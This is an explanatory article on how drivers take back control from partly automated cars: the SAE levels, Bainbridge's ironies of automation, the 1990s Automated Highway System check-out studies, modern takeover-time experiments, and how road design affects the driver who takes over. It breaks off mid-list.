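# Human takeover as a fallback in partly automated cars, and why roads should suit the driver who takes over

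## Who drives when the automation stops

Driving automation is hardware and software that does some or all of the work of driving for long stretches at a time. Emergency braking does not count, because it acts only for a moment. Almost all such systems work only on certain roads and in certain conditions. When a system reaches those limits or breaks down, someone or something else, which engineers call the fallback, has to drive the car or stop it safely. In most cars that steer and brake for themselves, the fallback is still the person in the driver's seat. How well that person does the job depends on the car, the person, and the stretch of road where the automation stops.

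### One trip at three levels

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards. Its scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a typical driver could). The fallback is in question at Levels 2, 3 and 4. A level applies to the feature in use, not the whole car, so the same car can operate at different levels at different times.

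An imaginary driver is going home by motorway in a car that has all three features. She drives to the slip road by hand, since none of them works on town streets. On the motorway she switches on Level 2, or partial automation. The car steers and controls its speed, but she must watch the road and be ready to correct the car at any moment, because a Level 2 system recognises only some of what is in front of it. If it misses something, she may get no warning.

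Further on, she reaches a traffic jam and switches to Level 3, or conditional automation. The car does all the driving and she may look away. This feature works only in dense traffic on motorways. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intended it to work, such as road type, speed, weather, time of day and the presence of lane markings. When the jam clears, the car is about to leave that domain, so it issues a takeover request, a signal that she must take control. SAE calls this a "request to intervene", and the term in UN rules is "transition demand". The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. The time budget is the time between the request and the point at which she must be in control, and the takeover is her return to manual driving.

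If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, some Level 3 cars can pull onto an empty hard shoulder. This brings the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. No Level 3 car can do this everywhere it operates, since a car that could would be Level 4. Where there is no shoulder, the car may stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights.

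At Level 4, or high automation, the car does all the driving, and SAE classes the person in the driver's seat as a passenger. Near the end of the motorway, the car may prompt that person to take the wheel. The prompt might sound just like a Level 3 takeover request, but safety does not depend on the response. If the person has fallen asleep, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself.

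### The supervisor and the standby

The driver's job at Level 2 differs from her job at Level 3. At Level 2 she supervises constantly. In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, wrote that the driver must monitor the automation, keep track of the traffic, understand what the system cannot do, and be ready to take full control at all times. At Level 3 she is on standby. SAE asks her to be "receptive" to requests to take over, and compares this to a fire alarm, which people can hear and act on without having watched it. She must also react to obvious faults that trigger no request, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to one side.

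*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a statistical review of 129 studies, lists the stages of a takeover: the driver perceives the signal, makes sense of it, chooses a response, gets hands and feet back to the controls, and then steers or brakes. Average takeover times in individual experiments range from under one second to almost twenty. A Level 2 driver who is supervising properly has completed much of this process before anything goes wrong. A Level 3 driver who was reading is what researchers call out of the loop, and has to rebuild a picture of the traffic from nothing. A Level 2 driver whose attention has wandered is just as far out of the loop, and is not guaranteed a signal to take over.

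SAE's levels describe what a manufacturer intends, and nobody can establish a level by testing the car. SAE says a Level 3 user who has improperly dozed off is therefore still the designated fallback. The definitions assign this job to a person but don't establish whether people can do it, which is one reason manufacturers fit driver monitoring systems, sensors that detect whether the driver is attentive or available.

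### Why keep a person in reserve

The case for human takeover starts from the limits of the automation. Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 is designed to work only under certain conditions, some of which can change within a few hundred metres. One of SAE's examples is a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. If the lines fade briefly, the system can use its digital map or follow the car ahead, but if they stay faded for longer, it has to issue a takeover request.

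People can also improvise in situations that no one programmed for. In another of SAE's examples, emergency crews are sending all traffic off the motorway because of a serious crash, and the driver takes over and follows their directions. Most drivers would manage this even if they had never encountered it before. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to remove or control, when few of their own procedures and designs would work without it. That seems right about people at work in general, but it doesn't establish how well a driver improvises in the first seconds after looking up from a screen.

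If nobody takes over, the car may stop in a live lane with traffic coming up behind it at motorway speed. A human fallback does not have to be very good to be better than that, so the case for one depends on where the car would stop. A driver adds much more on a bridge or in a tunnel with no shoulder than beside a wide, empty shoulder, where stopping is fairly safe. The case is weaker still at Level 4, because the car can carry out the stop unaided and, in driverless fleets, a remote human assistant can do some of the improvising.

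### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic objection to keeping a person in reserve predates partly automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process industries, where operators watch over automatic control systems, and took some examples from aircraft flight decks. Her argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Automation then removes the easy parts of the job and makes the hard parts harder.

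Takeovers get harder partly because skill fades without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who has only watched the process for a long time may have become a novice. Yet a manual takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

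An operator who has to act at once also has little information about what the process is doing. In the plants Bainbridge knew, operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for it. She also drew on wartime and post-war vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most operator training.

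Her points don't all apply equally to cars. The vigilance problem affects the Level 2 driver, whose whole task is to watch. Lacking a current picture of the situation is mostly a Level 3 problem. Loss of skill is harder to judge, because drivers still drive by hand at both ends of most trips, and their ordinary steering and braking skills probably fade less than a plant operator's manual skills. But drivers stop practising the motorway driving that the car now does, and they never practise suddenly returning to it.

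Bainbridge also sorted failures by speed, which may pose the more serious challenge to the human fallback. She thought a manual shutdown workable where operators have several minutes to diagnose the failure. Where a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process at all. Failures at motorway speed are uncomfortably close to the fast end of that range. A defender of the human fallback can answer that many handovers are foreseeable, such as the one at the end of a motorway, so the car can give notice, and that Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, whereas stopping in a live lane is neither simple nor cheap.

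Her remedies were regular spells of manual control and practice on simulators. A plant manager can schedule both, but a car maker can't make its customers do either and has to accept drivers more or less as they are. The remaining options are to improve the warning, extend the time budget and make the driving task easier, and the road determines a good part of that task's difficulty.

### The argument for changing the road

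The road-design argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Automation has limits.
2. At those limits, a person drives.
3. The limits often fall where the road is unusual. (This premise is empirical.)
4. So roads should not demand, in those places, what people do badly.

Almost by definition, automation at Levels 2 and 3 has limits, and a person drives when it reaches them. A Level 4 car can stop itself at its limits, so a person need not take over, and the argument for designing roads to suit that person is much weaker.

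Only evidence about where takeovers happen can establish that systems reach their limits where the road is unusual. SAE's examples of faded lane lines and a crash scene fit this claim, as do the missing lane markings that Zhang and colleagues mention, but these are illustrations of how systems work, not counts of events. The NTSB report describes a real case in which a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, steered into the gore (the triangle of pavement between a through lane and a diverging exit lane) at a left-hand exit in Mountain View, California. The board attributed this to the system's limitations. The driver, probably distracted by a phone game, did not respond. One crash cannot show a pattern, and many limits have nothing to do with road layout, such as a radar failure, a change in the weather, or a jam clearing on a plain straight. A proper test would match records of takeovers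 to road features and allow for how much automated driving takes place on each. If most takeovers happened on plain straights, the conclusion would still be decent advice, but automation would add little to the reasons for following it.

The other objection is cost. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, found in *Preparing Infrastructure for Automated Vehicles* (2023) that developers planned to use existing roads rather than ask for special ones, and that good maintenance would help them. It also judged that digital mapping, data and legal frameworks offered more potential in the near term than rebuilding roads. These findings weaken the case for large construction schemes much more than the case for repainting a worn line, or for choosing the more familiar of two layouts when a road authority is going to rebuild a junction anyway.

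### What drivers expect

Drivers make many of their mistakes because something surprises them. *Driver Expectancy in Highway Design and Traffic Operations* (Alexander and Lunenfeld, 1986), written at the US Federal Highway Administration, defines driver expectancy as a driver's "readiness to respond to situations, events, and information in predictable and successful ways". More loosely, it is what a driver assumes, from experience, will happen next on the road. The paper introduces the idea with the example of a light switch. People entering a strange room in the United States reach for a switch beside the door and push it up. If the switch is behind the door or upside down, they fumble, even though it is no harder to work than any other.

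They list many American roads that break the assumption. Most freeway exits are on the right, so drivers looking for an exit move right, and they miss a left exit or cut across late to reach it. At a lane drop, a through lane turns into an exit lane, and drivers have to change lanes to stay on the freeway. Where the joints in the pavement diverge from the painted lines, drivers on a wet night may follow the joints. Surprise also slows drivers' reactions. In one experiment they cite, people who were already driving braked about two thirds of a second after a signal they expected and nearly a second after one they did not, and some took more than 2.7 seconds.

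Alexander and Lunenfeld (1986) separate long-term expectancies, which drivers bring from years of experience, from short-term ones, which they form along the way. After several sharp bends that each had a warning sign, for example, a driver expects the next sharp bend to have one too. A Level 3 driver who has not looked at the road for twenty minutes has formed few short-term expectancies about it and must rely mainly on long-term ones. If that is right, standard layouts matter more to this driver than to someone who has been driving all along. Road engineers already use the term design consistency, which the Federal Highway Administration (2022) defines as the conformance of a highway's features with driver expectancy. But the National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), a current US handbook, includes a note that many of its statements about road users concern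 people driving "legacy vehicles", without driver-assistance features.

### Where the fallback is worth most

The value of a human fallback at a given spot depends on how well people handle that feature of the road and how well the automation handles it. The examples in the table are only illustrations, since systems differ.

| | Automation handles it well | Automation handles it badly |
|---|---|---|
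| **People handle it well** | A straight, clearly marked lane. Drivers seldom need to take over, and usually cope if a sensor fails. | A crash scene where police direct traffic to an exit. The fallback is worth most here, because the driver can do what the system cannot. |
| **People handle it badly** | A sharp bend after several gentle ones, on a road in the car's digital map. The fallback seems unnecessary until the system fails, and then it is weak. | A left exit with worn lane lines. The fallback is worth least, because control passes to someone likely to make a mistake too. |

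The sharp bend deserves the most thought. Drivers have trouble detecting a sharper curve after several gentler ones, as the National Academies note, while a car with a good map could slow down for it every time. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in a plant by correcting for it until it is beyond control. Automation could similarly hide a badly designed bend. If cars took it smoothly every day, few crashes would happen there, and a road authority that uses crash records to find dangerous sites would have no reason to inspect it. A driver who had to take over because a camera failed just before the bend would still face the bad design.

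A road feature's place in the table can change. An alert driver may handle a busy merge well but handle it badly three seconds after a takeover request, so for takeovers, more of the road belongs in the bottom row than ordinary driving would suggest. Software also keeps improving, but when a new version can handle left exits and still relies on the driver as its fallback, drivers are no better at left exits than before, and they get less practice because they handle them less often.

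## The Automated Highway System: a 1990s plan to test drivers before returning control

Long before partly automated cars went on sale, the United States planned a road on which cars would drive themselves, and the planners had to work out how drivers would take back control at the end of it. Congress called for this Automated Highway System in a 1991 transport law. According to the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program*, a review published in 1998, work began in 1992, with a prototype and test track due by 1997. In 1994 the Department of Transportation brought in a consortium of nine organisations from universities and industry.

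The aim was "hands-off, feet-off" travel. In most versions of the plan, automated cars would have their own lane or road and would travel in strings with very short gaps. The shortest gap researchers tested was a sixteenth of a second, or 1.8 metres at 65 mph, while ordinary freeway drivers tend to leave at least two seconds. The short gaps were much of the appeal. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported hopes of fitting up to three times as many cars onto existing roads, and a goal of opening automated highways to the public by 2020. But nobody can drive safely by hand two metres behind another car at that speed, so a driver who wanted to leave needed more room as well as a warning.

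### How check-out would have worked

The programme's term for the return to manual driving was check-out. The fullest account is in the Federal Highway Administration's *Precursor Systems Analyses of Automated Highway Systems* (1995), in a volume by the contractor Calspan. It describes a normal form, for the end of a trip, and an emergency form, for when the automation fails partway and the driver has to step in. A normal check-out might have gone like this:

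1. The system announces an exit and asks whether the driver wants to leave there. Any answer also shows that the driver is awake.
2. The car tests its manual controls. Most of its parts have been working throughout the trip, so the test covers only what a human driver needs and the automation does not, mainly the links from the steering wheel and pedals to the steering, brakes and throttle.
3. A signal appears in the driver's view of the road ahead. The driver has to respond in a way that takes some understanding, for instance by pressing a steering-wheel button that matches a number on a roadside sign.
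4. The driver holds the wheel, puts a foot on the pedal, and perhaps turns the wheel a little and taps the brake.
5. The driver takes control, and only then does the automation let go.

Calspan's team considered the last step critical. A driver who takes over by using the controls confirms by doing so that they have control, much as a driver today ends cruise control by braking. If the car gave control back instead, something would still have to confirm that the driver had it. The team also advised against keeping the manual controls and the automation active at the same time, because someone could then disturb the steering by bumping the wheel.

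Calspan built the tests into the handover because most conventional tests of human performance take at least five minutes, and drivers would not tolerate that wait at every exit. But a short test measures less. Someone who can match a number to a button is awake and can read, but may not have noticed the lorry in the next lane. The pass mark also had to balance the risk of holding back capable drivers against the risk of giving control to incapable ones. Calspan leaned towards a strict mark, but left the exact level to future experiments.

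A driver who failed the test could try again once or twice. After that, the system would either take the car on to the next exit or park it at the one the driver had asked for. Continuing to the next exit would give a drowsy driver time to wake up, but could take the car many miles in the wrong direction. Parking would require space at the requested exit.

Emergency check-out is much harder to defend. Time would be short, so the system would give only a minimal test and accept less certainty that the driver was ready, just when driving was likely to be difficult. Calspan proposed making drivers stay awake and monitor the automation, and testing them during the trip with questions about upcoming exits. If a driver stopped answering, the car would eventually park in a breakdown lane. Drivers could also press a "panic button" to make the car park itself, for example if a passenger had a heart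 attack.

Calspan expected that a car able to park itself in those cases would need no emergency takeover once the technology matured, but that early systems would still need one because they might fail in ways only a person could deal with. In the meantime, the driver would have had roughly the job of today's Level 2 supervisor, with the vigilance problem that Bainbridge had described.

Calspan did not produce a finished procedure, and concluded that nobody could design one until the rest of the system had taken shape. In a parallel study at Delco Electronics, *Precursor Systems Analyses of Automated Highway Systems*, Mangarelli, Cochran and colleagues (1995) discussed one process for dedicated lanes and another for lanes shared with ordinary traffic. As in Calspan's work, the system would prepare the driver before releasing the controls.

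### Leaving the automated lane in the Iowa simulator

While engineers designed check-out, other researchers tested what drivers did once they had control. For *Human Factors Aspects of the Transfer of Control*, Bloomfield, Buck and colleagues (1995) put 60 people in the Iowa Driving Simulator, a real Ford saloon on a moving platform inside a projection dome. Thirty-six were aged 25 to 34, and 24 were 65 or older. The simulated freeway had three lanes, with automated cars in the left lane and ordinary traffic in the other two. No barrier or transition lane separated the automated cars from the ordinary traffic, so drivers had nowhere to slow down between the two.

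Each driver made six trips in the middle car of a string of three. Cars in the automated lane travelled at 65, 80 or 95 mph, depending on the driver's group, with gaps of 1, 0.25 or 0.0625 seconds between them. After two to four minutes, a tone and a spoken message announced that the exit was 60 seconds away. To take control, the driver had to hold the wheel and press either pedal. The driver then had to move into the centre lane, where traffic averaged the speed limit of 55 mph, cross to the right lane and leave the freeway.

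| Average result | 65 mph lane | 80 mph lane | 95 mph lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the message to taking control | 13.4 s | 10.2 s | 10.9 s |
| Further time in the automated lane | 8.6 s | 11.1 s | 15.2 s |
| Speed on leaving the automated lane | 57 mph | 65 mph | 69 mph |
| Delay to the automated car behind | 1.4 s | 2.6 s | 6.7 s |

Drivers from the faster lanes stayed longer because they were braking, but they did not brake enough. Those from the 95 mph lane entered 55 mph traffic at nearly 70 mph, even though they had been told in the instructions that they would need to slow down.

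Three of them crashed as a result, all after moving from the 95 mph lane into the centre lane too fast for the gap they had chosen. Two hit the car in front, and the third swerved back to avoid doing the same and hit a string of automated cars. Drivers also made 14 incursions, in which a wheel touched or crossed the lane line but the driver did not complete the lane change. These occurred at all three speeds. Bloomfield and colleagues judged the rates over the 360 trips clearly unacceptable, though they had too few events for a statistical test.

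The three drivers who crashed had met the conditions for taking control, since each had heard the message, held the wheel and pressed a pedal. They would probably have passed check-out, which tests whether a driver is ready to drive, but they crashed because they merged at the wrong speed with nowhere to slow down first.

*Human Factors in the Automated Highway System*, a short government summary, reports collision and incursion rates of 1.4% to 5.6% of trips, compared with none when the same people changed lanes in practice drives. Two things weaken this contrast. First, the 1.4%, for collisions among younger drivers, seems to include two that the full report excludes, one caused by a glitch in the simulator's graphics and the other by a driver who missed the message and then changed lanes at full speed when an experimenter intervened. Second, the practice drives were short, and each person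 changed lanes only about twice, in light traffic, for a total of roughly 120 lane changes. On the trips where the ordinary lanes were equally quiet, drivers made 4 incursions in 180 exits. At that rate, one would expect only two or three incursions in practice, so finding none is mild evidence that leaving the automated lane was harder.

The speeds are better evidence, because they come from every trip. Bloomfield's team suspected a carry-over effect, in which people who have travelled fast under automation keep driving faster than they realise. The team also considered whether drivers had hurried to avoid missing the exit, but the drivers said they had plenty of time. Their ratings of how safe their speed had felt as they left the 95 mph lane were almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, which fits the idea that they had adapted to it. Drivers may also have kept their speed up to get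 out of the way of a car a few metres behind them. The experiment had no comparison group that drove by hand at 95 mph, so it cannot establish how much of the excess speed came from automation rather than from having gone fast.

A simulator of this age is good for comparing conditions, such as a 65 mph lane with a 95 mph one, but not for predicting crash rates on real roads. Nobody could get hurt, and the car had no right-hand mirror, although every lane change was to the right. The missing mirror probably did not cause the three crashes, which all began with a car ahead, but it may have contributed to the incursions. The task was also easier than it would be in real life because the drivers were expecting the message and had a minute to respond. They took about 17 seconds to take control on their first trip and 9 or 10 on later trips, and a motorist who rarely takes over might be more like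 a driver on the first trip. No driver had been away from the driving task for more than a few minutes, unlike the drivers in some modern takeover studies.

### Losing the automation on a bend

The sixth experiment in the series, reported in the Federal Highway Administration's *The Driver's Response to an Automated Highway System with Reduced Capability* (1996), came closer to an emergency. Another 60 drivers in the same simulator approached a stretch of about 800 metres, mostly a gentle left-hand bend, where the automation could no longer fully control the car. Depending on their group, they had to take over the steering, the speed or both. The cars were travelling at 80 or 95 mph, and the first warning came 20 seconds ahead.

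Drivers who took over the steering drifted towards the outside of the bend. By the end, the right side of the car was on average 39 centimetres from the edge of the lane if the driver was only steering, and 10 centimetres if the driver was also controlling the speed. The automation kept the car much closer to its line, yet the drivers rated themselves fairly successful at filling in for it. Planners had hoped to save land by making automated lanes narrower than the standard 12 feet (3.7 metres). Narrower lanes would have been adequate until the automation needed help, but the researchers advised against them, and suggested encouraging drivers to slow down and warning them about overshooting.

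This comparison also lacks a baseline, because nobody drove the bend by hand from the start. Some of the drift may be normal for people taking a bend at 80 or 95 mph. The simulation was also too easy in one respect. The cars in front and behind copied the driver's speed, so the gaps never changed and a driver who misjudged the speed could not run into the car ahead.

The experiment also tested the principle that the driver should take control. Half the drivers could do so at any time after the first warning. The other half had to wait for a countdown, after which the automation disengaged whether or not they were ready. Of the 30 who could choose, 11 waited on at least one trip until a final command to act. They all then took over, but a system that relies on the driver to start the handover needs a plan for drivers who don't.

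### What the studies asked of the road

Both sets of researchers ended up with requirements for the road. The Iowa team's reasons were partly about traffic. A driver who brakes in the automated lane delays the cars behind, so cars would have to travel further apart to absorb the delay. The team calculated that, with these longer gaps, a 95 mph automated lane would carry about 635 cars an hour, compared with 1,672 in an ordinary lane at 65 mph. Only the 65 mph automated lane, at 2,088, would carry more than the ordinary one. The way drivers left the system could therefore worsen the congestion it was meant to relieve. The team expected much higher capacities if drivers took control only after the car had left the automated lane.

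That suggests adding a transition lane, where the car can slow down and the driver can take over without blocking anyone. The case is reasonable but indirect, because the experiment did not include a freeway with such a lane. In most designs under discussion, the automation would have slowed the car to the speed of ordinary traffic before the driver took control. This might have prevented all three crashes, but slowing down also takes space.

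Calspan's check-out needed still more room, because the car keeps moving during the test. At 60 mph a 15-second test uses up a quarter of a mile. Three attempts at 120 mph, a speed some planners had in mind, use up a mile and a half. Slowing from 90 to 60 mph adds more than 200 metres. The Federal Highway Administration volume lists what the road would need when things did not go to plan:

| Situation | What the road needs |
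|---|---|
| The driver fails the test | A parking area, or a transition lane long enough for the car to rejoin the automated traffic or leave the highway |
| Cars are too close together for manual driving | A longer transition lane in which the gaps can open up |
| The weather or road surface is bad | A longer transition lane, with time for extra testing |
| The car breaks down, or someone in it falls ill | A breakdown lane or a parking area |
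| The whole system fails | A breakdown lane or parking area, and longer transition lanes |

Calspan's proposal for longer transition lanes for older drivers lacks good evidence. Calspan said older drivers had spent more time in the centre lane in Iowa, but Bloomfield's team found that younger drivers stayed there about 70% longer. The case for parking areas is stronger. If a system does not return control because the driver is not ready, the car needs somewhere to stop, and only the road can provide it. European researchers have since proposed refuge areas for much the same reason.

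All this would have been expensive. Calspan's list also included wider bridges and tunnels, and in some versions a breakdown lane along the entire route. Planners of a purpose-built highway could at least consider these features, but a company selling a car for existing roads cannot.

The programme never reached a public highway. According to TR News, the Transportation Research Board's magazine, the board's review committee agreed that the programme should not continue, though it praised the consortium's work as bold and innovative. The committee recommended that the government keep working with industry on automated vehicles and pay particular attention to the social and human factors issues they raised.

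## The takeover experiments: how long drivers need and how well they then drive

The automated-highway researchers gave most of their drivers a minute's notice. Since about 2010, researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on takeovers at Levels 2 and 3, usually with much less notice. The average takeover time across them is under three seconds, but that time covers only part of what a driver has to do.

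### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet at 120 km/h when her car issues a takeover request. She goes through the stages that Zhang and colleagues list, from perceiving the signal to steering or braking, but she also has to look up at the road and put the tablet down before she can reach the controls. After taking over, she still needs time before she steers and looks around like someone who has been driving all along.

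The steps overlap and can change order. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues point out in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* that a driver may understand the situation before touching the controls or take the wheel without understanding it.

Most researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first steers or brakes. A common rule is that manual driving starts when the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way down. By this rule, a driver who jerks the wheel after 1.5 seconds has a short takeover time even if she never checked a mirror. Researchers therefore also measure takeover quality, which covers how hard the driver braked or swerved, how well she kept her lane, and how close she came to hitting something. They often measure closeness by time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed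 speed. Studies report quality less often than time, though. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies that reported takeover times. Only nine also reported time to collision, and eight reported crash rates.

### A typical trial

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly representative experiment at Delft University of Technology. Each driver wore eye-tracking glasses and sat in front of three screens while a simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway. Meanwhile, the driver watched a blue box move around and, in the harder versions of the task, pressed a button whenever it returned to where it had been one or two moves earlier. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car beeped three times and displayed a message.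 A crash was blocking the lane seven seconds ahead. The driver had to press a button to take control, change lanes to pass the crash, and hand control back.

Each of the 57 drivers did this nine times, with different tasks and amounts of traffic, which gave 466 usable takeovers. Drivers who had been more alert, and had glanced at the road more often, pressed the button sooner. Takeover time depended more on how demanding drivers found the takeover and how capable they felt. But they gave those ratings afterwards, so some may have called a takeover demanding because they had just been slow. Slower drivers also tended to check their side mirrors more, which is a sensible thing to do when taking over.

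### Why more notice makes drivers slower and better

In *"Take over!"* (2013), one of the field's best-known experiments, Gold and colleagues gave drivers a time budget of either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle in the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists the results beside those of later experiments, including one by Wu and colleagues (2024) with four time budgets. The last column of the table shows the time budget minus the average takeover time.

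| Experiment | Speed | Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 120 km/h | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| Gold and colleagues | 120 km/h | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 60 km/h | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 60 km/h | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 60 km/h | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 60 km/h | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

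When Gold's drivers had two extra seconds of notice, they acted about 0.8 seconds later, which left them about 1.2 more seconds afterwards. According to Schwarz and colleagues, drivers with five seconds' notice braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. Drivers with more notice acted later because they used some of the time to decide what to do.

The same pattern appears across the 129 studies in the review by Zhang and colleagues. In studies that compared a longer time budget with a shorter one, the longer budget added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover time. Zhang's team explains this with an idea from braking research, that people do not always act as fast as they can. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and sit up properly before taking over. A very short takeover time may therefore be a bad sign, since it usually means the driver had no choice but to act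 quickly.

More notice probably stops helping at some point. The review by Liang and colleagues describes an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as notice increases beyond the time a driver needs, then get worse when it becomes needlessly long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. There is less evidence for the decline than for the improvement, and some findings conflict with it. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15.

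The same review proposes setting each budget by adding a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time. Earlier researchers' recommended budgets imply an average buffer of six seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

That six-second average is a poor guide to a safe time budget because it partly reflects what researchers chose to test. In eight of the eleven experiments, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. The recommendations range from five to fifteen seconds, and the ten-second minimum in UN rules falls in the middle.

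In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues isolated the effect of notice by not letting drivers take over early. Sixteen drivers leaving a simulated traffic jam, with no emergency, regained control exactly 5 or 50 seconds after being asked to take over. Over the next minute, drivers given 50 seconds' notice controlled their speed better and were more aware of the situation.

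### The slowest drivers

A time budget has to suit slow drivers as well as average ones. In *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving*, Naujoks, Mai and Neukum measured how long drivers who were reading took to put their hands back on the wheel. Some drivers saw only a flashing symbol on the centre console, while others also heard a tone.

| Time to hands on the wheel | Symbol only | Symbol and tone |
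|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.04 s | 1.99 s |
| Average | 6.19 s | 2.29 s |
| 95th percentile | 20.95 s | 5.57 s |

The medians are almost identical, but the averages differ because a few drivers with no tone took a very long time to respond. Someone took around twenty seconds, which is not apparent from the average of about six. The two groups had only 21 and 22 responses, so each 95th percentile depends on just one or two of them. These percentiles show that very slow responses happen, but not how often.

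Takeover times typically have this lopsided shape, with most drivers close together and a long tail of slow ones. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a higher average also had a wider spread, so the average gives some information about the tail. But the average leaves out drivers who never responded, as sometimes happened, and Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. If one takeover in a thousand went badly wrong, an experiment with 466 takeovers would have about a 63% chance of missing such cases entirely.

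Takeover times vary even more when nothing is urgent. Wang and Zhou (2026) report in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that Eriksson and Stanton (2017) recorded non-urgent takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers could choose when to take over, so the slowest may have been in no hurry. Schwarz's drivers behaved similarly when they received three warnings, ten seconds apart, as they approached a motorway exit. Some took over after the first warning, but the largest group waited about 22 seconds, until just after the third and most urgent one, much like the drivers in the 1990s who waited for the final command.

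### After the hands are back on the wheel

In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) kept observing drivers after they took over. According to Schwarz and colleagues' summary, drivers took around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely. Drivers who expected the handover steadied their steering sooner. At 120 km/h, a car covers 1.3 kilometres in 40 seconds, so a driver who took over one kilometre before a junction could still be stabilising the car when she reached it.

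Schwarz's own experiment had similar results. Twenty people drove in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa while answering trivia questions on a tablet. They took control after 4.1 seconds on average, excluding the motorway exit, but many needed more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern of looking at the road. Their steering also varied more during the first 30 seconds than afterwards. The researchers concluded that drivers might be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after taking control.

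The figure for glances is probably too high. Schwarz's team measured how much of a moving 17-second window each driver spent looking ahead, and counted 70% as normal. If the window covered the preceding 17 seconds, even a driver who looked ahead continuously would need about 12 seconds to reach 70%. Some of the extra steering may also have come from the events, which included a work zone and a sharp bend. The researchers didn't present a second hazard while drivers were still settling, so the danger in those seconds is a reasonable inference rather than a measured result. A driver whose steering is a little uneven may still be perfectly able to brake.

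### Phones, tablets and age

A driver's earlier activity affects takeover time mainly if it occupied her hands. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time. A visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a mounted screen, added only 0.29 seconds, and listening or thinking tasks had no clear effect. Moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. Closed eyes added about 1.2 seconds, though few studies tested this.

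A later meta-analysis, *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, also found that drivers took longer to take over after activities that occupied their hands or blocked their view of the road. Takeover time depended as well on how much the activity differed from driving in the kind of thinking it required.

This may explain why the tasks made little difference in a recent experiment. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had 38 drivers hold a conversation, do a spoken memory task or do nothing before taking over. None of these required holding a device, and none clearly changed how long the takeover manoeuvre lasted, but the type of hazard did. Drivers took about 15 seconds from their first action to deal with a pedestrian who walked into the road, and about 6.5 seconds less to deal with a crashed car, partly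 because a moving pedestrian takes longer to deal with than a stationary wreck.

Having nothing to do before a takeover may also be no advantage. Drivers in Azimi's study rated takeovers as less mentally demanding after the memory task than after no task, and those in Pampel's study kept to their lane less well in the first ten seconds if they had not been playing a game. Both samples were small, but the results fit the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described.

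Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Zhang's team suggests that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by being more cautious and less absorbed in other tasks. Few studies have included anyone over 80. Drivers with similar takeover times may also drive differently afterwards.

### Whether a hard location makes a takeover worse

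If a human fallback is only as good as the driver's ability to handle the road, takeovers should go worse where the road is difficult. Few researchers have tested this directly. Many put an obstacle on an otherwise easy road, and the Delft team used only straight roads, to reduce simulator sickness. Zhang's review groups curves with road works and slowing traffic. Takeovers in that group took 2.3 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for simple takeovers on straight roads, but they were also more urgent, so the difference is weak evidence of the road's effect.

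The experiment by Naujoks and colleagues comes closest to a proper test. Their 16 drivers were travelling at 50 km/h in dense traffic on a simulated three-lane motorway. The request came at the moment the system reached its limit, in one of three places:

- a straight stretch where the lane markings ended, so the driver had little to correct;
- the start of a work zone, where the driver had to change lanes to follow temporary markings;
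- a bend, where there was no obvious reason for the request.

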